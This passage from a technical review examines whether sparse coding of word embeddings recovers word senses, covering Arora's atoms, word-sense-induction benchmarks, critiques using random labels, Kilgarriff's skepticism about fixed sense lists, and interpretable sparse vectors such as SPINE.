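Several of these are very good. The algorithm separated the coil in a car's suspension from the source of a stream without a list of meanings or access to the text. Arora's group warned that the last atom or two are often mistakes, and said that this had happened here. The opera singer atom for *tie* has no obvious connection with any of the word's meanings. The mistake for *spring* is harder to identify because the climate atom fits the season reasonably well, although one of its nearest words is the fragment *ppen*.

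The atoms don't correspond to senses one to one. Two of the atoms for *tie* are about sport, and the season sense of *spring* seems to be spread over dates, flowers and climate. Other senses are missing from the first five atoms, such as a tie between relatives or a sudden spring into the air. Arora and colleagues suggested showing a person the 20 atoms closest to the word, which usually included the missing senses.

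The results for *bank* are less impressive. One atom is about finance (*hsbc*, *citibank*) and another is about rivers (*tributary*, *watershed*). The other three contain general words such as *believe* and *why*, words common in South Asian place names, and occult terms.

Zhu, Noraset and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Sense Definition Modeling Using Word Sense Decompositions*, applied the same method to word2vec vectors for 50,000 common words and obtained 4,058 atoms. They also published the coefficients for *cabinet*:

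| Coefficient | Words nearest to the atom |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | parliament, ministerial |
| 0.93 | closet, cupboard, drawers |
| 0.81 | ministry, deputy, bureaucrat |
| 0.47 | stoneware, china, dinnerware |
| 0.47 | appointee, elected, appointed |

*Cabinet* has two main meanings here, furniture and a group of ministers, but five atoms. The atoms for crockery and political appointments reflect topics that come up around cabinets, not further meanings of the word. This is expected if atoms represent topics, and it makes the number of atoms a poor guide to the number of senses.

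### Positive coefficients and meaningless atoms

K-SVD allows negative coefficients, but almost all the coefficients Arora and colleagues found were positive. Flipping the signs of both an atom and its coefficients leaves the reconstructed word vectors unchanged, so the finding is that nearly all of an atom's nonzero coefficients share the same sign. They tentatively suggested that the topics in which a word occurs explain its appearances better than the topics in which it doesn't. Positive coefficients are also consistent with sense superposition, which has positive weights. Sparse autoencoders normally rule out negative coefficients by design, so their positive coefficients aren't evidence of a similar pattern.

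The atoms of a word were also usually quite different from one another. The algorithm encourages this because, after each choice, the remainder of the word vector is at right angles to all the atoms chosen so far. A near-copy of one of those atoms overlaps little with the remainder, so it is unlikely to be chosen next.

The main text of the 2016 paper reports around 100 atoms with no apparent meaning, but the appendix describes a larger clean-up. The researchers merged the atoms from five runs into a set of 2,376 and then cut it to 2,095. The removed atoms included the 25 that appeared in the most words' decompositions, some of which the researchers attributed to systematic biases in the vectors or the text. This fits Mu and Viswanath's finding that all word vectors share a common component, because the atoms needed to rebuild that component would appear in many words' decompositions.

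Other discarded atoms grouped the user names of Wikipedia editors, or the surnames of people called Albert. The researchers could detect these automatically, because the words nearest to such an atom were not especially similar to each other. But the surnames do all follow the same first name. Sparse coding finds whatever regularities help it rebuild the vectors, and some of them have nothing to do with meaning.

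### Atoms as senses

The researchers hoped atoms would help build lexical databases automatically. In the 2016 paper, they used the atoms of a word and its inflected forms to find Wikipedia sentences that illustrate the word's different senses. For *ring*, the first of the seven sentences was about commutative rings in algebra, a sense missing from WordNet.

Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, took this further by building WordNets for French and Russian. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, each with a definition. Their program translated a French word into English, collected every WordNet meaning of the translations, and then judged which ones applied to the French word. For example, *foie* translates as *liver*, which has four meanings in WordNet. Two, the organ and the food, are meanings of *foie*, but another,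 a person who lives in a place, is not. The program turned each candidate meaning into a vector, using its translated synonyms, related entries, definition and examples, and accepted the meaning if that vector was close enough to the French word's own.

The group added atoms as a refinement, using 2,000 of them with k = 4, and found that going beyond a few thousand only produced repetitive senses. Because this was too few atoms to capture WordNet's fine distinctions, they narrowed each atom to a handful of words close to the atom, to the ambiguous word and to each other. They used these clusters to adjust the threshold for accepting a meaning and to recover rejected meanings that resembled an accepted one.

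The test used 600 words in each language, for which native speakers had marked the correct meanings. The score, from 0 to 100, penalizes wrong inclusions more than omissions.

| Method | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to translated synonyms | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| Fuller vectors for each meaning | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| Fuller vectors plus atoms | 68.4 | 65.2 |

The atoms helped, but most of the improvement came from the fuller vectors. Khodak and colleagues added the atoms mainly to recover correct meanings that the program was missing. Instead, the share of correct meanings it found fell slightly in both languages, from 59.5% to 58.7% in French, and the atoms helped by reducing the number of wrong meanings.

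Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to write a dictionary definition for each atom of a word. The network took the word's vector and one atom as input, and its training data was about 111,000 definitions from WordNet and an Oxford dictionary. For *cabinet*, it wrote one definition about a small room for storing things and another about a legislative body.

Human judges assessed the new program's definitions for 180 highly ambiguous words and found 71% completely wrong, compared with 76% for an older program that wrote a single definition from the whole vector. Recall, a score for how many of a word's senses the definitions covered, rose from 0.036 to 0.116. Part of that increase came from writing about three definitions per word instead of one, but precision also rose, from 0.155 to 0.204. The poor scores are weak evidence about the atoms themselves, because the older program did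 no better without them.

Definitions written from the 10% of atoms with the largest coefficients had an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for all atoms. Zhu's group suspected that these atoms represent a word's dominant senses, which are easier to define. The difference could also arise because many of the atoms with small coefficients are noise.

### Atoms as topics

Atoms have probably been more useful for describing what a collection of texts is about. Researchers usually do this with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. LDA works from a table of which words occur in which documents, whereas k-SVD works from word vectors. The random-walk model connects the two approaches because its formula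 turns any direction, including an atom, into a probability for every word.

*Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues, 2022) used this connection to study accounts of more than 300,000 violent deaths in the United States. Public health workers wrote the accounts from police and coroners' reports. The researchers trained word vectors on the accounts and decomposed the vectors into a shared set of 225 atoms. To find the topic of a passage, they averaged the vectors of ten neighbouring terms, giving rare terms more weight. They then removed the component that all passages shared and chose the atom closest to the result.

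Many of the topics were not among the database's existing categories. The terms nearest to one topic, which the researchers labelled "preparation for death", included *deeds*, *prepaid funeral* and *burial*. Those nearest to another, "everything seemed fine", included *ate breakfast* and *watched television*. Such labels depend on human judgement. In *Talk of Family*, which applied the method to interview transcripts, two researchers independently labelled each atom from its 25 nearest words, then discussed their disagreements.

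In the 2021 preprint, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues chose the number of atoms by trying values between 15 and 2,000. Beyond about 225, the atoms' lists of nearest words began to overlap heavily, while the fit to the word vectors improved only slowly. With 225 atoms and k = 5, the dictionary accounted for 63% of the variance in the vectors. Allowing more atoms per word raised that figure but made the words nearest to each atom less alike, which made the atoms harder to interpret.

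The preprint also compares the atoms with 100 LDA topics from the same accounts. Each atom's top words had an average cosine of 0.58 with one another, compared with 0.18 for LDA. This comparison favours the atoms, because their lists consist of the words closest to a single point in the space where the cosines are measured. The researchers claimed only that their method found narrower topics, not that it was better in general. They had to remove very common words such as *the* before LDA gave interpretable topics, but k-SVD did not require this.

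Finally, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues checked the atoms against information outside the vectors. They subtracted the average vector of words such as *he* and *men* from that of words such as *she* and *women*, and measured how closely each atom pointed in the resulting direction. The most masculine topic was the military, and the most feminine was sedative and pain medication. Across all 225 topics, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how much more often a topic occurred in accounts of female victims than of male ones. Some correlation was expected, since an account of a woman's death is full of words like *she* and *her*. The result is still good evidence that the atoms represent real topics in the text, but not that they separate the senses of ambiguous words, because the study never used the coefficients that link each word to its atoms.

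## Did the recovered senses match real ones, and could the tests tell?

The atoms for *tie* and *spring* may look convincing partly because the researchers chose which examples to print, and because people are good at finding a theme in a list of related words. Arora and colleagues therefore compared their method with human judgements in three tests. The program had to sort passages by the sense of an ambiguous word, rate how similar in meaning two words were in their sentences, and pick a word's real senses from a list that also contained false ones.

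The method did reasonably well on all three tests. But other researchers later found that ordinary word vectors did just as well at picking out the real senses, and that sense vectors built from random labels could raise scores on the similarity test. The sorting test is the best evidence of the three that the method can tell senses apart.

### Sorting passages by sense

*SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) described a contest for programs that discover word senses without a dictionary. The organizers collected 8,915 test passages, mostly from news sources, for 50 nouns and 50 verbs. Annotators had already labelled the sense of the word in each passage, and the words averaged 3.8 senses each. Programs had to group each word's passages by sense but didn't have to name the senses.

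Atoms belong to words, not to passages, so Arora's group needed a way to decide which atom applied in a given passage. They combined two kinds of evidence:

P(a | c, w) ∝ P(a | w) · P(a | c) / P(a)

Here a is an atom, w is the ambiguous word and c is the text around it. P(a | w) comes from the word's coefficients, and P(a | c) depends on how closely the atom's direction matches a vector for the surrounding text. Dividing by P(a) prevents an atom that fits most texts from counting twice. In a report on a goalless match, *tie* should get a high probability for its match-results atom and a low one for its clothing atom. The program then averaged the word's atoms, weighted by these probabilities, to get one vector for each passage. It clustered these vectors with a variant of k-means.

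The contest used two measures. The paired F-score looks at every pair of passages that the program put in the same group. Precision is the share of those pairs that have the same sense, recall is the share of all same-sense pairs that the program found, and the F-score is their harmonic mean. The V-measure is also a harmonic mean, of two quantities based on entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty:

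homogeneity = 1 − H(S | K) / H(S)

completeness = 1 − H(K | S) / H(K)

S is the correct sense and K is the program's group. Homogeneity is high if you can predict the sense from the group, and completeness is high if you can predict the group from the sense.

Suppose that *tie* occurs in 100 passages, 80 with the clothing sense and 20 with the match sense. On a scale from 0 to 100, three possible groupings would get these scores:

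| Grouping | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 0 | 81 |
| 100 groups of one | 20 | 0 |
| Correct groups of 80 and 20 | 100 | 100 |

A single group contains every same-sense pair, so its recall is perfect, and 68% of its pairs are correct because one sense is so common. Its V-measure is zero because being in the group gives no information about the sense. With 100 groups, each group holds one use, so there are no pairs to count, but every group is perfectly homogeneous, which is enough for a V-measure of 20. A program that can't tell the senses apart can therefore raise its F-score by making fewer groups or its V-measure by making more.

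To judge a method, it helps to compare it with random grouping into the same number of groups. Pedersen (2010), in *Duluth-WSI*, had entered a series of random baselines in the contest, which make this possible:

| Method | Groups per word (approx.) | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 1 | 0 | 63.5 |
| Random | 2 | 2.3 | 47.8 |
| Atoms | 2 | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Random | 5 | 5.3 | 27.6 |
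| Atoms | 5 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| Random | 10 | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| UoY, a contest entry | 12 | 15.7 | 49.8 |

The atoms beat random grouping on both measures, with two groups and with five. So they contain some information about senses, or at least don't destroy the information in the surrounding text. The table doesn't show which, because the method also uses a vector for the surrounding text, and Schütze had shown that clustering such vectors can separate senses without atoms.

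The scores are also low. With two groups, the atoms' V-measure is below that of ten random groups, and their F-score is below that of a single group. None of the 26 contest entries beat the single group on F-score either. Manandhar and colleagues concluded that the field lacked unbiased measures for this task. The test can still show a large improvement, though. HyperAI's leaderboard *Word Sense Induction On Semeval 2010 Wsi 1* lists a method based on the language model BERT with a V-measure of 40.4 and an F-score of 71.3, so the older methods' low scores were not entirely due to the test.

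### Senses as intersections

Atoms are topics, so they poorly fit senses that can occur in a text about anything. In *Geometry of Polysemy*, Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016) gave the example of *launch* in the sense of starting something new. The contexts of that sense may have little in common, so they need not form a cluster. Mu's group proposed that they share a single direction instead.

The method represents each context by a subspace, a flat slice through the space of word vectors. The program takes about ten content words on each side of the ambiguous word and finds the three dimensions that best account for those words' vectors. Three dimensions captured at least 45% of the variation in a typical context. Four captured at least half, compared with about 20% expected for the same number of random words.

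If a word has one meaning, its contexts' subspaces should all pass close to one direction, which should be near the word's own vector. *Typhoon* had an average cosine of 0.69 with the subspaces of its 14,829 Wikipedia contexts, compared with 0.31 for random contexts. For an ambiguous word such as *crane*, the contexts about birds should meet in one direction and those about machines in another. To find the shared direction of a group of contexts, the program chooses the unit vector u that maximizes

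Σ_c Σ_n (u · u_n(c))²

where u₁(c), u₂(c) and u₃(c) are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of context c. The rest works like k-means. The program starts with random directions, assigns each context to the direction closest to its subspace, recalculates the directions, and repeats.

On the SemEval passages, this method had a V-measure of 7.3 and an F-score of 57.1 when limited to two groups, and 14.5 and 44.1 when limited to five. Both times, its V-measure was a little higher than the atoms' and its F-score a little lower, so neither method is clearly better. Mu and colleagues argued that theirs could make finer distinctions because it doesn't have to express every sense through one shared set of atoms. For example, it separated being "on the air" from the air force and from air that smells of shellfish. But like the older clustering methods, it handles each word separately.

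Mu's group also questioned sense superposition. As they merged more random words into pseudowords, a weighted sum of the original vectors soon became a poor fit for the pseudowords' vectors. They called the hypothesis "fragile" because many words in ordinary language are ambiguous at once. Arora and colleagues' 2018 pseudoword experiment found a milder decline, but the methods differed. Mu's group merged many words at once while keeping the vectors of all other words fixed, and trained each case only once.

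Puzzlingly, the researchers also found that the intersection directions of different words and senses were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.13 for ordinary word vectors. The directions could still separate the senses of one word, but they were useless for comparing one word with another. To get usable sense vectors, the researchers had to label every occurrence with its group and retrain word2vec on the labelled text, much as Huang and colleagues had done.

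### Picking senses out of a lineup

Arora's group designed a test, called the police lineup, that they could also give to people. It uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet. College students described each sense with eight related words, taken from dictionary definitions and example sentences. For one sense of *axe*, these were *handle*, *harvest*, *cutting*, *split*, *tool*, *wood*, *battle* and *chop*. The program receives an ambiguous word and a list that mixes the word's real senses with senses of other words, and it has to pick out the real ones.

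When the program picked four of 20 candidate senses, 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the real senses. Random picks would be right about 18% of the time and find about 20% of the real senses. Since the words have only 3.5 senses on average, even a perfect program could get at most about 88% of its picks right. Graduate students at American universities took the same test, and the program did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them, who had been using or learning English for seven to ten years. In the 2016 version of the test, three older programs that clustered the words found near the ambiguous word did little better than chance. Many of their clusters had a clear topic but didn't match any meaning of the word. For example, one cluster for *abstract* was *dog*, *dogs* and *breed*.

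These are impressive results, but the atoms may not deserve the credit. The program gave each candidate sense L a score for each atom a of the word w:

score(a, L) = s(a, L) − average + s(w, L) − average

The similarity s is the square root of the sum of squared dot products with the eight words, and each average is over all atoms or all words. Arora and colleagues included the second half of the formula, which uses the word's whole vector, because the atoms alone were too coarse to match WordNet's senses.

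Mu and colleagues ran the test with ordinary word2vec vectors, which have no separate senses, and they did as well as the atoms. Mu and colleagues' own sense vectors did only slightly better. All three methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases. For example, all three failed on *bat* meaning to flutter one's eyelashes, a sense that is rare in Wikipedia.

Sense superposition explains why the plain vectors did so well. If the vector for *crane* is roughly a sum of a bird part and a machine part, it will have a high dot product with words for birds and words for machines, so the program can recognize both senses without separating them. The lineup is therefore good evidence that a single vector contains information about several senses, contrary to what many researchers had assumed, but not that sparse coding separates them correctly.

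### Similarity in context

For the remaining test, Arora's group used Huang and colleagues' collection of 2,003 word pairs, in which people had rated the similarity of two words, each shown in a sentence. The program gave each word a vector for its use in that sentence, using the same weighted average of atoms as in the sorting test, and compared the two vectors. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.652. Huang and colleagues had reached 0.657, but they had trained new vectors for every sense, while the atoms came from existing vectors.

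Ordinary skip-gram vectors, which ignore the sentences, had a correlation of 0.622, so much of the test doesn't depend on knowing which sense a word has. This is unsurprising because many of the test's words have one main meaning, and a word's single vector is usually close to its most common sense.

Mu and colleagues separately evaluated the 241 pairs in which the same word appears in two different sentences, where senses matter most. A single vector per word gives all these pairs a similarity of 1, so it cannot tell them apart. Mu and colleagues' best correlation on these pairs was 0.27. One older multiple-vector method scored 0.68 on the full test but only 0.21 on these pairs, so a method can score well on the full test with a very limited ability to distinguish senses.

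### Random labels

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018), in *Coming to Your Senses*, asked whether word similarity tests could measure knowledge of senses. Many papers had reported higher scores with several vectors per word than with one, and had taken this as evidence that the vectors captured different senses. If the gains came from capturing senses, perfectly accurate sense labels should improve scores the most.

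To find out, they trained vectors on OntoNotes, a text collection in which people had labelled word senses by hand. They trained one set with a vector for each labelled sense and another that ignored the labels. They then compared both sets with human ratings of the 353 word pairs that Reisinger and Mooney had used, and with the sentence-based ratings from Huang's group. They also did this with pseudowords in Wikipedia, where the correct labels are known. The table gives rank correlations multiplied by 100:

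| Text and source of senses | Ratings | One vector per word | One vector per true sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, hand-labelled | 353 pairs | 44.7 | 41.3 |
| OntoNotes, hand-labelled | In sentences | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Wikipedia, random words merged | 353 pairs | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Wikipedia, random words merged | In sentences | 64.3 | 55.2 |

Using the true senses lowered the scores in every case. OntoNotes has only 1.5 million words, and dividing a word's occurrences among its senses leaves little text for each vector. The shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also fell on Wikipedia, which is about a thousand times larger.

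The researchers then assigned occurrences to senses at random, and in most cases the scores still rose. They shuffled the sense labels that two published methods had produced, and trained the vectors again. The method in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (Li and Jurafsky, 2015) had raised the correlation on the 353 pairs from 61.0 to 67.8. With shuffled labels, it rose from 60.5 to 68.2. Random labels also raised the other method's scores on both sets of ratings. When the researchers added random labels to ordinary skip-gram training, the score rose from 65.7 to 67.3 on the ratings in sentences but stayed flat on the 353 pairs, at 69.8 compared with 70.

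Dubossarsky's group offered a statistical explanation. Suppose that a word doesn't have one true vector but a different one in each context, so that the vectors of two words are random variables X and Y. If the similarity of the words is the average dot product of these vectors, then

E[X · Y] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two vectors vary together. A single vector per word estimates only E[X] or E[Y], so the dot product of two single vectors leaves out the covariance. Splitting the text into small samples, estimating both vectors in each sample and averaging the dot products would include it. Dubossarsky and colleagues argued that dividing a word's occurrences into senses has a similar effect, even if the division is random. With too many groups, each vector would come from too little text and the benefit would disappear.

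The argument is incomplete because the covariance appears only when the program compares vectors from the same sample. These tests usually average over every pairing of one word's groups with the other's, and if the groups are random, most pairings compare vectors from unrelated samples, whose covariance is about zero. A simpler possible explanation is that training adds random error to each vector and averaging several vectors cancels part of it. Dubossarsky and colleagues presented their analysis as only a partial explanation, and the experiment with shuffled labels doesn't depend on it.

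The result for true senses also calls for caution, because the researchers compared two words by averaging over all their senses, which discards the distinctions between senses at the last step. They chose this method because it had been among the most successful in earlier studies, whereas picking the single most suitable sense had usually done much worse. The result shows that the reported gains didn't come from knowledge of senses, but it leaves open whether the sense vectors were accurate, and the researchers said they took no position on that.

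The criticism applies directly to only one of the three tests of the atoms, similarity in context, which uses the same ratings. An improvement from 0.622 to 0.652 on those ratings is weak evidence about senses, because random labels can produce gains of a similar size. The specific cause may be different here, though, since the atoms come from existing vectors, without splitting the text or retraining. The surrounding text influences the atoms' weights, which might improve the comparison even if the atoms weren't senses. Replacing the atoms with random directions would help to test this, and researchers now run similar controls on sparse autoencoders.

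The criticism doesn't affect the sorting test, which compares groups of passages with hand labels and gives random groups low scores. It also doesn't affect the lineup, whose weakness is that ordinary vectors do equally well on it. The pseudoword experiments on sense superposition are unaffected too, because they compare vectors directly and don't use similarity ratings.

### Do separate sense vectors help in practice?

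If ordinary vectors really lose the meanings of ambiguous words, programs that use them should improve when they get a vector for the right sense instead. Li and Jurafsky tested this on several language tasks. Their program gave a word a new sense vector whenever its context was different enough from earlier ones, and then represented each occurrence by an average of the word's sense vectors, weighted by how well each fitted the context. The researchers also tried combining this vector with the word's ordinary one. Because that doubles the number of entries from 50 to 100, they compared it with ordinary vectors of 100 entries. The scores are accuracies, except for sentence relatedness, which is a correlation with human ratings:

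| Task | Ordinary, 50 | Sense, 50 | Ordinary, 100 | Combined, 100 | Ordinary, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |

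The sense vectors gave a statistically significant improvement on the first three tasks but not on the last two. Li and Jurafsky thought sentiment depends mostly on words such as *good* and *bad*, whose senses tend to have the same sentiment. But ordinary vectors with 100 entries did about as well as, or better than, sense vectors with 50, and ordinary vectors with 300 entries scored highest on every task. The advantage on sentence relatedness was also no longer significant with an LSTM, a more capable network that can control which information it keeps as it processes a sentence.

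Li and Jurafsky suggested that a single vector mixes a word's different senses, and that a neural network can extract the part it needs. This fits sense superposition well. But their experiment didn't include shuffled labels, so some of the gains on the first three tasks could come from something other than senses.

Kober, Weeds and colleagues (2017), in *One Representation per Word*, found that even simple addition can recover much of the information about which sense of a word is meant. They added the vectors of the words in each phrase, then compared the similarities between phrases with human ratings. Ordinary word2vec vectors had an average correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, while a set of sense vectors reached at most 0.39. Part of the problem was the usual way of choosing senses, which picks whichever ones make the two phrases most alike. It gave *wave hand* and *leave company*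 a similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.08 when the researchers chose the senses by hand.

In a second test, the program had to find the sentence that used a word in the same sense as a given sentence. For example, *black hatred* matched *black smear campaign*, and *black coffee* was among the wrong answers. Ordinary vectors, added to those of the neighbouring words, did as well as the sense vectors or better. If the vector for *black* contains several senses, adding the vector for *coffee* should strengthen the part connected with drinks. However, counting the words that two contexts had in common was also competitive, so part of the success may come from the neighbouring words alone.

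These results support the idea that a single vector keeps much of the information about a word's senses. They also make separating the senses less urgent in practice, since a program that uses the surrounding words can often work without it. Atoms are more useful when a person wants to see what a vector contains.

### Is there a correct list of senses?

The sorting test and the lineup both use a list written by people as the right answer, but such lists differ. Kober and colleagues noted that the Oxford dictionary lists five senses of the noun *bank*, while WordNet lists ten and separates the financial institution from its building. Mu's group found that the SemEval data labels *guarantee* with four different senses in sentences where, in their view, it always meant a formal promise.

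They therefore built a new sorting test with broader senses, using 50 words from the lineup and 6,567 passages from Wikipedia. With up to five groups per word, their method's V-measure was 34.4, compared with 14.5 on SemEval, and its F-score was 58.2, compared with 44.1. Some of the difference probably comes from the text, since they had also trained their vectors on Wikipedia. But the comparison suggests that a method's score can depend heavily on how finely the test's senses are divided.

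Atoms usually draw coarser distinctions than WordNet. For instance, the senses of *bank* as a financial institution and as its building probably share an atom, because they occur in the same kind of text. But atoms can also be narrower than senses, as with the two sports atoms for *tie*, so making the dictionary larger or smaller would not fix both problems.

Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, argued that there is no fixed list of senses to recover. Linguists have proposed tests to decide whether a word has two senses or one general meaning. If Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes, they both brought fish or both brought weapons, which suggests that *pike* has two senses. If Tom raised his hand and so did Dick, one may have raised the left and the other the right, so *hand* has one general meaning. But if Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry, it is unclear whether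 she could have bought plants and he food. Kilgarriff found little evidence that the tests help in such unclear cases, which are the ones where people need them.

He proposed that senses are groups of examples and exist only relative to a purpose. Lexicographers collect sentences that contain a word, put similar ones together and write a definition for each group. They often have to decide whether to combine two groups or keep them apart. Either choice may be reasonable, and they decide based on who will use the dictionary. Most of the 715 examples of *handbag* in a large collection of British English fit the ordinary definition, but a couple of dozen don't, including several in which the handbag is a weapon. Whether that use deserves its own entry depends on how common it is and how easily a reader could work it out.

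The purpose of sparse coding is to rebuild word vectors accurately from a few shared parts, so by Kilgarriff's reasoning we shouldn't expect it to produce the same groups as a dictionary written for people. A mismatch with WordNet is therefore not necessarily an error, but this also makes it harder to define what an error would be.

Kilgarriff's argument is weaker for words such as *crane* and *pike*, whose uses fall into clearly separate groups. He accepted that such words are ambiguous, and dictionaries written for very different readers would still separate the bird *crane* from the machine. An atom can also be wrong under any reasonable list of senses, as the atom of opera singers is for *tie*. Clear cases like these test the atoms more fairly than WordNet's finer distinctions do, but they cover only part of what people mean when they say a word has several senses.

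## Were sparse word vectors easier for people to understand?

While Arora's group looked for senses, other researchers wanted a person to be able to name every dimension of a word vector, whether or not it matched a dictionary sense. They largely succeeded, and people found sparse vectors easier to read than ordinary ones in every study described here. It is hard to say how much easier, because the same method got very different scores on the usual test in different experiments.

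Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2018), in *SPINE*, used the word *mathematics* to illustrate the problem. They took the dimensions in which its GloVe vector had the largest values and listed the words with the most extreme values in each. One list was *intelligence*, *government*, *foreign* and *security*. Another was *robes*, *tito*, *aviation*, *backward* and *dioceses*. This is unsurprising because rotating all the vectors together changes their entries but preserves every dot product, so the training objective does not favor interpretable axes.

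A preference for zeros removes this freedom, since rotating a vector that is mostly zeros usually makes many of them nonzero. Many of these methods also rule out negative values. Subramanian and colleagues justified both choices with psychology experiments in which people listing the properties of things tended to name a few characteristic ones and leave out what was absent. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges and erratic weather, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

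### The word-intrusion test

To measure readability, these researchers used a test that Chang and colleagues had devised for topic models in 2009. A judge sees five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, gave this example:

*naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*

The first four words rank highest on one dimension. The intruder, *identity*, ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top 10% of another. The second condition presumably stops the intruder from standing out just because it is an odd word. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a much higher score means that people can see what the top words have in common.

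The words in a dimension can be only loosely related. *Naval* and *marine* go together, and so do *industrial* and *technological*, but the two pairs have little to do with each other. A dimension that mixes two themes can still pass the intrusion test if the intruder fits neither.

### Sparse coding with a penalty

One of the first methods was non-negative sparse embedding, from 2012. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE)*, started from counts of the documents and grammatical relations in which about 35,000 words occurred, and compressed the counts with SVD. They then looked for a dictionary D and coefficients a_w that minimize

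Σ_w ( ‖x_w − D a_w‖² + λ ‖a_w‖₁ ), with no negative coefficients

Here x_w is the compressed vector of word w, and ‖a_w‖₁ is the L1 norm of its coefficients, the sum of their absolute values. Like the basic SAE, the method penalizes each nonzero coefficient, whereas k-SVD limits their number.

With 1,000 dimensions, the five largest coefficients for *apple* were:

| Coefficient | Topic | Two of the top words |
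|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Fruit | mango, pear |
| 0.26 | Music files | converter, aac |
| 0.14 | Processors | pentium, intel |
| 0.13 | Electronics and phone companies | samsung, motorola |
| 0.11 | Fruit | cherries, pears |

Murphy and colleagues pointed out that no dimension mixed the fruit with the company. But the company has three dimensions and the fruit has two, apparently one for singular nouns and one for plurals, so the dimensions, like the atoms of *tie*, don't match senses one to one. In an intrusion test, the dimensions were significantly more coherent than those of the SVD vectors. The researchers wanted readable dimensions for studying brain scans, and at their best the new vectors predicted brain activity about as well as the SVD vectors did.

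Faruqui and colleagues applied the same idea to vectors that were already trained, including GloVe and skip-gram. They added a small penalty on the length of the dictionary's directions. Without it, the program could lower the L1 penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller, without making the coefficients any sparser. Their main version allowed negative coefficients. Another version allowed only zero or positive coefficients and then replaced every nonzero one with 1, which reduced each word to a list of the dimensions it belongs to.

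They turned 300-entry GloVe vectors into vectors with 3,000 entries, of which 91% were zero. Each word still had about 270 nonzero entries, nearly as many as before, whereas Arora's group allowed five. Even so, three judges found the intruder 71% of the time with the sparse vectors, compared with 57% with the original ones.

The sparse vectors also did better on seven language tasks, with an average score of 75.2, compared with 71.0 for the originals. The version with only zeros and ones scored slightly higher still. Readability may not explain the improvement, because the programs doing these tasks had at least ten times as many inputs. For GloVe, the average rose steadily as the number of dimensions grew from 300 to 3,000.

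### SPINE: an autoencoder for word vectors

SPINE replaced the search for coefficients with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes 1,000 weighted sums of a word vector's 300 entries, sets negative results to 0 and caps the rest at 1. Its decoder rebuilds the word vector from these values. Training minimizes

average ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ_h max(0, ρ_h − 0.15)² + average Σ_h z_h (1 − z_h)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, z_h is the value of unit h for one word, and ρ_h is that unit's average value over all words. The middle term, the average sparsity loss, penalizes any unit whose average is above 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by having the value 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse at all. The last term, the partial sparsity loss, prevents this by penalizing values between 0 and 1. Adding it made the vectors 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction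 error.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but at the same reconstruction error the resulting dimensions were less coherent. They suggested that this was partly because the penalty depends only on the total of the values, not on how they are distributed among the units. Suppose two units can only be on or off. If one is always on and the other always off, the L1 penalty is the same as if each were on for half the words, even though the first arrangement doesn't distinguish any words from each other. The average sparsity loss is higher for the first arrangement (0.72) than for the second (0.25).

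Three crowd workers judged each of 300 randomly chosen dimensions. Their majority answer was right for 68% of the SPINE dimensions made from GloVe vectors and 75% of those made from word2vec vectors. For the original GloVe and word2vec dimensions, it was right 23% and 26% of the time, barely better than guessing.

SPINE also separated some meanings. Among the dimensions it made from word2vec, the strongest for *remote* included one with *villages* and *hamlet* and another with *button*, *click* and *keyboard*.

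But SPINE had an advantage in this comparison. Its developers chose its settings using an automatic measure of how coherent each dimension's top words were, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. Faruqui's group had chosen the settings for their method using a word similarity test.

### Dimensions as probabilities

Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya (2019) objected in *Word2Sense* that the coefficients of atoms are hard to interpret because they can be negative or much larger than 1. They instead used a version of LDA. It treats all the words that occur near *tie*, anywhere in the text, as one long document and estimates which topics make up that document. They called the topics senses. They found 3,000, merged near-duplicates to leave about 2,250, and kept the 75 largest for each word. The values for each word are positive and add up to 1.

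For *tie*, the three largest senses were about knots, clothing and sports results. For *cell*, the three largest were all biological, the prison sense ranked tenth, and the spreadsheet sense ranked above it. In the intrusion test, judges were right about 75% of the dimensions. This is nearly the same as SPINE's score, which Panigrahi and colleagues took from the SPINE paper without repeating the experiment.

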